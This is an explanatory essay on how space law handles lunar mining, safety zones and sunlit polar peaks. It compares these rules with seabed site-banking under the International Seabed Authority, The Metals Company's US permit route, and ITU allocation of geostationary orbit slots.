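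Under Article 11 of the Moon Agreement, nobody can own the Moon's surface, what lies beneath it, or resources "in place". The parties promise to set up an international system to govern mining when it "is about to become feasible". They would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. Until then, scientific missions may use lunar minerals in amounts suited to their needs. Article 4 also requires the parties to consider the interests of future generations, the closest space law comes to the concern behind the long reflection.

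The agreement is less strict than its reputation suggests. The words "in place" can be read to allow a company to own ice after extracting it, and no article imposes a moratorium on commercial mining. But a country that joins has to accept a system whose terms nobody has written, so an investor can't tell what share of a mine's profits they would have to give up, or whether the future body would allow the mine at all.

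Few governments accepted those terms. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, none of them the United States, Russia or China. France and India signed but never ratified. By contrast, *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty.

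The space lawyers Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) found that critics of the Moon Agreement objected almost entirely to common heritage and its apparent effect on property rights, and thought most of the criticism was unjustified. Finnigan (2023), writing for the group For All Moonkind, which wants to preserve historic lunar sites, reports that countries whose companies invest in mining dislike a "top-down" system, which could take years to set up.

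Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012 but gave notice in January 2023 that it would leave a year later. It had signed the Artemis Accords less than six months before giving notice, according to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, found the decision unsurprising given the country's plans for a space industry.

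### National laws and the Artemis Accords

The United States adopted the permissive reading in a 2015 law. *Space Diplomacy Toward a Legal Regime for Space Resource Activities* (Riordan, Machoň and Kozák Csajková, 2026) recounts that the law promotes Americans' right to recover space resources commercially but disclaims sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg passed its own law in 2017, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan followed. In April 2020, President Trump issued an executive order stating that the United States does not view space as a global commons.

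Later that year, NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for $1. NASA made the agreements to show that a company could own and sell lunar material, not because it needed the soil.

The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020, spread this view. Their signatories affirm that extracting resources isn't inherently national appropriation. Oman became the 61st signatory in January 2026, and Uzbekistan became the 77th on 19 October (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). The accords aren't binding, and neither China nor Russia has signed them. But Finnigan points out that if enough countries follow the same practice, it can become customary law, which doesn't depend on a treaty. Some parties to the Moon Agreement, including Australia and the Netherlands, have also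 signed the accords.

Together, these steps move the law towards first possession, at least for what a miner digs up. The accords go further by providing for safety zones, which are areas around a base or mine where other people's activities might cause harmful interference. Signatories are supposed to announce their zones, keep them no larger than the work requires, and end them when the work ends. They also promise to respect free access, so a safety zone is officially a request for others to coordinate and doesn't bar them from entering.

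Governments might treat safety zones as a right to keep others out, though the Outer Space Treaty gives them no such right. In the summer of 2025, Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting head, ordered the agency to speed up work on a lunar nuclear reactor of at least 100 kilowatts. China and Russia had announced plans for a reactor of their own by the mid-2030s, and Duffy warned that the first country to build one could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hamper American plans. Under the treaty, a reactor's owner could justify a zone only as protection against accidents and radiation. Duffy's warning assumed that other countries, including the United States, would stay out anyway. The governments that raced to Katanga and Fashoda also expected rivals to stay out of territory claimed first.

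The contest is mostly for the Moon's south pole. In December 2025, Trump set targets of landing Americans on the Moon by 2028 and, by 2030, having the first parts of an outpost in place and a reactor ready to launch. China plans to land astronauts by 2030 and to work with Russia to build a research station near the pole by about 2035. Lunar schedules often slip, so these dates are a better guide to the two countries' goals than to who will arrive first.

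### The talks at the United Nations

Belgium first put space resources on the agenda of the COPUOS legal subcommittee in 2017. According to Riordan and colleagues, some delegations thought existing law was enough and feared that new rules would hold back innovation. The subcommittee didn't set up a working group until 2021.

The group has a draft set of principles, but its members disagree about the central question of whether extracting resources is national appropriation. A proposed clause would state that extraction "does not inherently constitute" such appropriation, which is the position of the Artemis signatories. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), by Space Renaissance International, which has observer status, lists this clause among four proposals on which the group had no common understanding in October 2025.

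In April 2026, the chair, Steven Freeland, reported that members were going through the draft in order, starting with the preamble and definitions. The United Nations transcript *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* records a plan for up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, with the aim of reaching consensus by 2027. Any of COPUOS's more than 100 members can block consensus. Even if they agree, the principles may have little force, because a draft COPUOS preamble includes a bracketed statement that they create no binding rights or obligations.

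### A wire on a peak of eternal light

Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski (2016) argue in *The Peaks of Eternal Light* that a country could use a piece of wire to keep others away from the best places on the Moon, without building a mine or even a reactor.

The Moon's axis tilts by only about 1.5 degrees, so at the poles the Sun circles close to the horizon all year. A few ridges and crater rims there are high enough to stay in sunlight almost all the time. Solar panels on them would rarely stop working, and equipment would avoid most of the extreme cold of the two-week lunar night. Some of these ridges overlook craters that have been dark for billions of years and may contain ice, so a miner could have power and water close together.

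| Area | Square kilometres |
|---|---|
| The Moon's surface | 38 million |
| Permanently dark craters | About 38,000 |
| Peaks of eternal light | About 1, or a few on a later estimate |
| A circle with a radius of 2 km | 12.6 |

The 2016 paper estimates that the peaks cover one square kilometre, or roughly one part in 38 million of the Moon's surface. (It also gives their share as a hundredth of a billionth, which doesn't match that area.) Near the south pole, the brightest patches at ground level are only a few hundred square metres each. Putting solar panels on masts helps, because at a height of ten metres, one region of 200 by 500 metres gets sunlight more than 90% of the time.

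In the thought experiment, a country sends a small rover to unroll a wire at least 100 metres long and hang it from posts along one of these ridges. The wire is a radio telescope for studying the Sun at wavelengths longer than ten metres, which Earth's atmosphere blocks. The peak suits the telescope because astronomers who study changes in the Sun want data without gaps. Nearby electrical equipment would drown out the signal, and a passing rover might knock over the posts, which would stand in loose soil.

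The country then relies on two articles of the treaty. Article XII opens all equipment on the Moon to visitors from other countries, but they must give notice and avoid interfering with normal operations, and any visit to the wire would interfere. Article IX lets a country ask for consultations if it thinks another's planned activity could cause harmful interference. Rivals could use this article to object before the wire went up, but afterwards its owner could use the same article to object to any rovers they planned to send.

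The experiment's owner would not have to claim the ridge, and would be unwise to. It would ask others to respect the experiment, and no court or other body has the job of deciding whether that request is reasonable. Elvis and colleagues call this "quasi-property" and think a single country or company could occupy all the peaks this way.

The legal argument is plausible, but it would protect the wire only as long as rivals cared about obeying the law. A country that drove a rover up to the ridge would face complaints but no penalties. Other countries might dismiss the telescope as a pretext. In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's whaling in the Antarctic was not for scientific purposes. By then, Japan had been running research hunts there since the 1980s. Whoever held a ridge for that long on a similar pretext might have built mines around it before anyone ruled.

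Ordinary landings create exclusion zones too. *Concentrated Lunar Resources* (Elvis, Krolikowski and Milligan, 2021) reports that NASA recommends landing at least two kilometres from equipment already on the surface. A circle of that radius covers several times the area of all the peaks combined, although they are too scattered to fit inside one. Better navigation could reduce the risk of landing on equipment, but not the spray of rock and dust from the engines, which grows as landers get heavier. Some of the dust at the Apollo 12 site left fast enough to escape the Moon.

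A latecomer could land outside the zone and send in a rover, though it would carry much less equipment than a lander. The first arrival could then arrange its solar panels in a ring and join them with cables, so that no wheeled rover could get through without causing damage. Elvis and colleagues suggest that the latecomer might respond by building a rover with legs.

"The Peaks of Eternal Light: A Near-Term Property Issue on the Moon" (2016) proposed several remedies for exclusive use of the Moon's sunlit peaks, including licences that expire unless renewed and compensation for countries that can't use the peaks. It also proposed that scientists judge whether the space an experiment occupies is proportionate to its purpose. A 100-metre wire that closed off a square kilometre of sunlit ground might fail that test.

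Solar power on the Moon may not always depend on the few sunlit peaks. Towers a kilometre high might be possible in the Moon's weak gravity and would reach sunlight from many more places, but their long shadows would fall on other people's solar panels. Nuclear reactors would make sunlight less important, but each would probably have its own safety zone.

### Mining a million times more

Elvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the dark craters may contain up to a billion tonnes of water, though the figure is highly uncertain. A mine that took 1,000 tonnes a year would need a million years to use up that much, but if extraction grew a millionfold, the water would last one year.

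If the mine started at 1,000 tonnes a year and doubled its output every year, it would reach the limit proposed under the one-eighth principle after 17 years and use up all the ice after about 20, with half of it mined in the last year. The permissive reading sets no limit on quantity, so the last half a billion tonnes would have the same legal basis as the first 1,000, which nobody could reasonably call an appropriation of the Moon. The word "inherently" in the Artemis Accords implies that some extraction might count as appropriation, but governments haven't agreed how much would.

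The same reading would allow machines to dismantle Mercury one load at a time. *A mining code for regulating lunar water ice mining activities*, a proposal for rules on prospecting and exploration at the lunar poles, argues that without regulation the first lunar mining companies would have reason to extract more than they needed. That incentive would be much stronger if they could use what they extracted to build more mining machines.

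Self-replicating machines also make it harder to distinguish land from property. Under the Outer Space Treaty, an object's presence on a celestial body doesn't affect who owns it, even if it was built there. If a robot turns lunar rock into another robot, the first robot's owner can argue that the rock has become their equipment, which others must not disturb. A critic could answer that the treaty protects existing ownership but doesn't create it. The dispute matters little for one robot but would matter a great deal if the robots covered half the Moon.

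The Moon Agreement requires its 17 parties to negotiate before large-scale mining begins. But even if the UN working group finishes on time, it will have taken six years to agree on non-binding principles, and an industry that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in that period.

### Beyond the solar system

The Moon Agreement covers only celestial bodies within the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty has no such limit, so its ban on appropriation applies to planets around other stars as well as to the Moon. A government would also remain responsible for a company's probe after it left the solar system.

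The treaty binds governments on Earth more than it binds settlers. People born around another star might consider themselves an independent country that had never signed it. A government that wanted to claim a star could also leave the treaty by giving one year's notice. If it gave notice on the day it launched a probe to the nearest star at half the speed of light, it would be free of the treaty more than seven years before the probe arrived.

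## How seabed sites and satellite orbits were reserved for latecomers

In the Moon Agreement, governments promised to eventually write rules for sharing what miners dig up. They have already written many such rules for the deep seabed, including one that reserves a second mining site for poorer countries each time a rich country claims one. They have also reserved orbital positions above the equator for every country's satellites. Both arrangements are decades old and now face companies that do not want to wait for others.

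### The common heritage of the seabed

In 1873, the crew of the British survey ship HMS *Challenger* found lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. These nodules contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese, and the main field is the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, warned that the countries with the best technology might divide the ocean floor among themselves, and proposed that it should belong to everyone.

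The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, concluded in 1982, adopted Pardo's idea for the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. No state may claim any of it, and countries must share the financial benefits of mining fairly, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). Miners can own the nodules they collect, but only if they follow the Convention. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, grants the contracts. It is also supposed to run its own mining business, the Enterprise, which has yet to mine anything.

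The original terms could require a mining contractor to sell its technology to the Enterprise and to pay the ISA as much as 70% of its highest profits. Most industrial countries stayed out until a 1994 agreement dropped these terms. The United States helped negotiate the changes but never joined.

### One site for the miner and one for the bank

Anyone from a developed country who wants to explore for nodules must offer the ISA an area large enough for two mines, divided into two parts of equal estimated value. The ISA chooses which part to keep in a "site bank" for the Enterprise and developing countries. Because the applicant doesn't know which part the ISA will choose, it has a reason to divide the area fairly.

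Suppose a company has found one field worth $7 billion and another worth $3 billion. If it offers them as the two parts, the ISA will keep the better one and leave the company with $3 billion. If the company redraws the boundary so that each part is worth $5 billion, it gets $5 billion whichever part the ISA chooses. The company therefore does best to divide the area into parts of equal value.

This works only if the ISA can tell which part is better. If the two fields looked equally good, the ISA would have to guess, and the company would still get $5 billion on average from the uneven split. If the company doctored its survey to make the $3 billion field look slightly richer, the ISA would keep that field and leave the company the one worth $7 billion.

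Applicants must therefore hand over all their survey data, and a commission of experts checks that the two parts match. But the International Seabed Authority (2024) reports that in some reserved blocks the samples were up to 100 kilometres apart, and that its data are not good enough to classify the deposits properly. An unequal division is harder for the experts to detect if the applicant has disguised it.

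For two other kinds of deposit, metal sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, applicants may offer the Enterprise a stake in a future joint venture instead of a site. All the sulphide applicants and three of the four crust applicants have done so. The ISA allowed this because finding two equal sites for these minerals is hard. The option also suits applicants, because they give up nothing until there is a mine to share.

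### Who received the reserved sites

By 2024, the site bank had received about 1.39 million square kilometres of nodule fields. Contractors sponsored by seven developing countries had taken up 36% of that area.

| Sponsoring country | Area received (km²) | Who had given it up |
|---|---|---|
| Nauru | 74,830 | Germany, Russia and a mostly East European group |
| Tonga | 74,713 | Germany, Japan, South Korea and France |
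| Kiribati | 74,990 | South Korea |
| Singapore | 58,280 | A British company |
| Cook Islands | 71,937 | A Belgian company, GSR |
| China | 72,745 | Russia, China and the East European group |
| Jamaica | 74,916 | South Korea, a British company and the East European group |

One Chinese organisation gave up a site, and a Chinese state mining company was later able to take back part of it because the Convention treats China as a developing country. The Cook Islands took over everything GSR had given up in its application, then explored it in partnership with GSR.

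NORI and TOML, the contractors for Nauru and Tonga, are both subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company (TMC). The Convention requires a company using a reserved site to be under the "effective control" of a developing country, but doesn't define the term. If it means that the country regulates the company, registering a subsidiary in Nauru may be enough. If it means that the country's own people own and run the company, NORI probably wouldn't qualify. ISA members were still discussing the definition in July 2026.

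Nauru has about 12,000 people and could hardly mine the deep Pacific without a foreign partner. The reservation gave it bargaining power, since TMC needed a sponsor to get the site. But nobody has mined the international seabed commercially, so the ISA has had no profits to share. One delegate worried that even once mining began, it might earn the ISA "little money".

### The American route around the ISA

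A 1980 American law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, lets the US government license mining in international waters. Few companies had shown interest in it for decades. In March 2025, during an ISA meeting, TMC announced that its American subsidiary would apply under that law. On 24 April, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed, including the parts beyond any country's jurisdiction. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes the order and the dispute that followed.

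The subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for many of the same areas that TMC's other subsidiaries, NORI and TOML, already held under ISA contracts. Greenpeace told ISA members that the American application used data NORI and TOML had collected under those contracts. If so, TMC sought permission from the United States using the results of surveys it had made under exclusive rights from the ISA.

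The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said that any unilateral mining of the international seabed would violate international law. In July 2026, the ISA's members reaffirmed that only the ISA may regulate mining there. China, Russia and the African Group complained that applications made outside the ISA system overlapped about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise, nearly a tenth of what remains in the site bank. American officials replied that they had announced the applications but not yet approved any.

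The members did much less than they said. They could not even agree to ask a court for its opinion on unilateral mining. In July 2025, the ISA had opened an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations, and NORI and TOML brought a case over it before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. On 18 July 2026, the Chamber let the inquiry continue but required the ISA to respect the companies' right to a fair process. The ISA extended NORI's contract for five years that same month, as Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports. Several governments insisted that the extension would not limit what the ISA could do after the inquiry. For now, TMC remains in the ISA's system while applying to the other one.

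NOAA has moved faster than the ISA. In August 2026, it published TMC's combined application for exploration and mining (The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026)). Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had certified the exploration part without letting the public see the supporting documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). On 9 November, TMC said it expected a decision on both parts by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)).

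Like TMC, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. has applied to NOAA. It said in June that the agency had found its exploration application in "substantial compliance" with the rules (Schuler (2026), in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*). In November, the US government awarded its first leases to explore for deep-sea minerals in American waters. One company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre, according to Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*. Those leases don't conflict with the Convention, because the ISA has no authority over a country's own waters.

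The ISA still has no rules for commercial mining. Its members have been negotiating a mining code since 2014 and have not agreed on how to share the money from mining. They will miss their latest target of finishing the code in 2026, and they meet again in March 2027. The delay suits the 46 countries that want a moratorium or a pause.

But delay also makes the American route more attractive. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit that arrives five years later is worth 38% less today. A company facing that wait would do better with an American permit, unless the permit cut its expected profit by more than 38%, for instance because foreign banks, insurers or smelters refused to deal with the company.

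### Places in a ring above the equator

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a fixed dish can point at it. This geostationary orbit is a single ring, so if satellites using the same frequencies had to stay two degrees apart, only 180 would fit, fewer than the number of countries.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, gives priority in most frequency bands to whoever files first. A government files by telling the ITU which orbital position and frequencies it wants for a satellite. Anyone who files later has to avoid interfering with that satellite or negotiate with its owner. The first filer must start using the position within seven years, but can then keep it by replacing old satellites with new ones.

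Orbital positions were claimed on a first-come basis, and filing is much cheaper than building a satellite, so governments and companies have filed for "paper satellites" that they had no real plan to launch. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) explains that they could use these claims to keep out competitors, bargain with them, or sell or lease the position to someone who had a satellite. Around 1990, Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people, used the same tactic as larger countries and filed for 16 positions, far more than it could use. After other operators objected, it settled for six and offered to lease them for about $2 million a year each.

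Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and other equatorial countries had already tried a bolder approach in the Bogotá Declaration of December 1976, where they claimed the parts of the ring directly above their territory. They argued that the orbit exists only because of Earth's gravity and is therefore a natural resource of the countries below, not part of outer space. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above one of these countries would need its permission, while the parts of the ring above the high seas would be the common heritage of mankind.

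The physical argument was weak, since Earth's gravity also holds the Moon in orbit. The claimants had no way to remove a satellite, and other countries ignored them. But the declaration drew attention to a real risk that the ring would fill up before poorer countries could launch anything. In 1982, governments added a clause to the ITU's basic treaty that called for taking into account the needs of developing countries and the geographical situation of particular countries.

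### The 1988 plan

In 1988, an ITU conference gave every member country at least one allotment in geostationary orbit, consisting of a position, a set of frequencies and a service area covering the country's own territory. A country keeps its allotment even if it never launches a satellite. The planners had room for every country because two satellites can use the same frequencies from nearby positions if they serve countries far apart. They also allowed most positions to shift a little so that one country's choice would not block another's.

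Small countries can rarely use the allotments the plan gave them. A satellite might cost $200 million, or about $2,000 for each person in Tonga, and Tonga's allotment would let it serve only Tonga. Many countries have left theirs unused. The conference also applied the plan mainly to frequencies that few commercial satellites were using, and left the popular ones to whoever filed first.

Even an allotment that never expires can lose its value. Under similar plans for television satellites, other operators could add satellites as long as they kept interference within limits. The small amounts of permitted interference added up until some countries' allotments were barely usable. In 2019, the ITU let those countries, many of them in Africa, file for replacements ahead of everyone else.

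### Constellations that the plan doesn't cover

The 1988 plan does not affect who fills low orbits. In July 2026, SpaceX's Starlink had more than 10,700 of the roughly 16,200 working satellites there, according to Phenomenal World. Operators of low-orbit constellations must avoid disrupting geostationary satellites, but otherwise their priority depends largely on when their governments filed.

The plan in its present form would be hard to extend to low orbits. A Starlink satellite circles Earth in about 90 minutes and passes over many countries, so there is no position above Tonga to reserve. Governments would have to reserve frequencies instead, or part of the room at each altitude, and Starlink already uses much of both.

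Countries have filed for paper satellites in low orbit too. In 2021, Rwanda filed for about 327,000 satellites, some 20 times the number working there today. Under rules that the ITU adopted in 2019, an operator must launch a tenth of a constellation within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all of it within 14, or accept a smaller one. These deadlines discourage speculation, but they also favour whoever can launch fastest, and they stop a country from using a filing to hold a place for later generations.

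Countries still control who may sell satellite service on their territory, though this can be hard to enforce. Iran complained to the ITU that Starlink was operating there without a licence. An ITU board sided with Iran. It asked the United States and Norway, which had filed for Starlink's satellites, to have the terminals in Iran disabled, but smuggled terminals kept working.

### When a reserved share survives

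Powerful countries still file with the ITU because its approval helps protect their satellites from interference, which they can't easily prevent alone. Two satellites using the same frequencies in the same part of the sky can ruin each other's signals, whichever country is stronger. The United States therefore has good reason to take part even though nobody could force it to. It has also given up little by accepting the reserved positions, so their survival is weak evidence that it would give up something it badly wanted.

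Nodules are different, because a ship can collect them whether or not the ISA agrees. The ISA's permission is valuable mainly because other countries recognise it. A company that depends on foreign investors and buyers needs that recognition much more than one with American investors and customers and the support of the American government. If Nauru had issued its own permits in defiance of the ISA, few banks would probably have taken them seriously.

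A reserved share is therefore likely to last only if the gatekeeper's permission is valuable and every major power needs it. Both conditions might hold for an early space industry, because its owners would still need radio frequencies, launch sites and customers on Earth. Governments could then use site banking for asteroids or lunar ice. The cut-and-choose method might also help people divide galaxies of very different value.

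But a first mover whose machines kept doubling in number might own almost all the industry in space by the time it had used up its own half. It would then need nothing from Earth, so the gatekeeper would have nothing to withhold from it.
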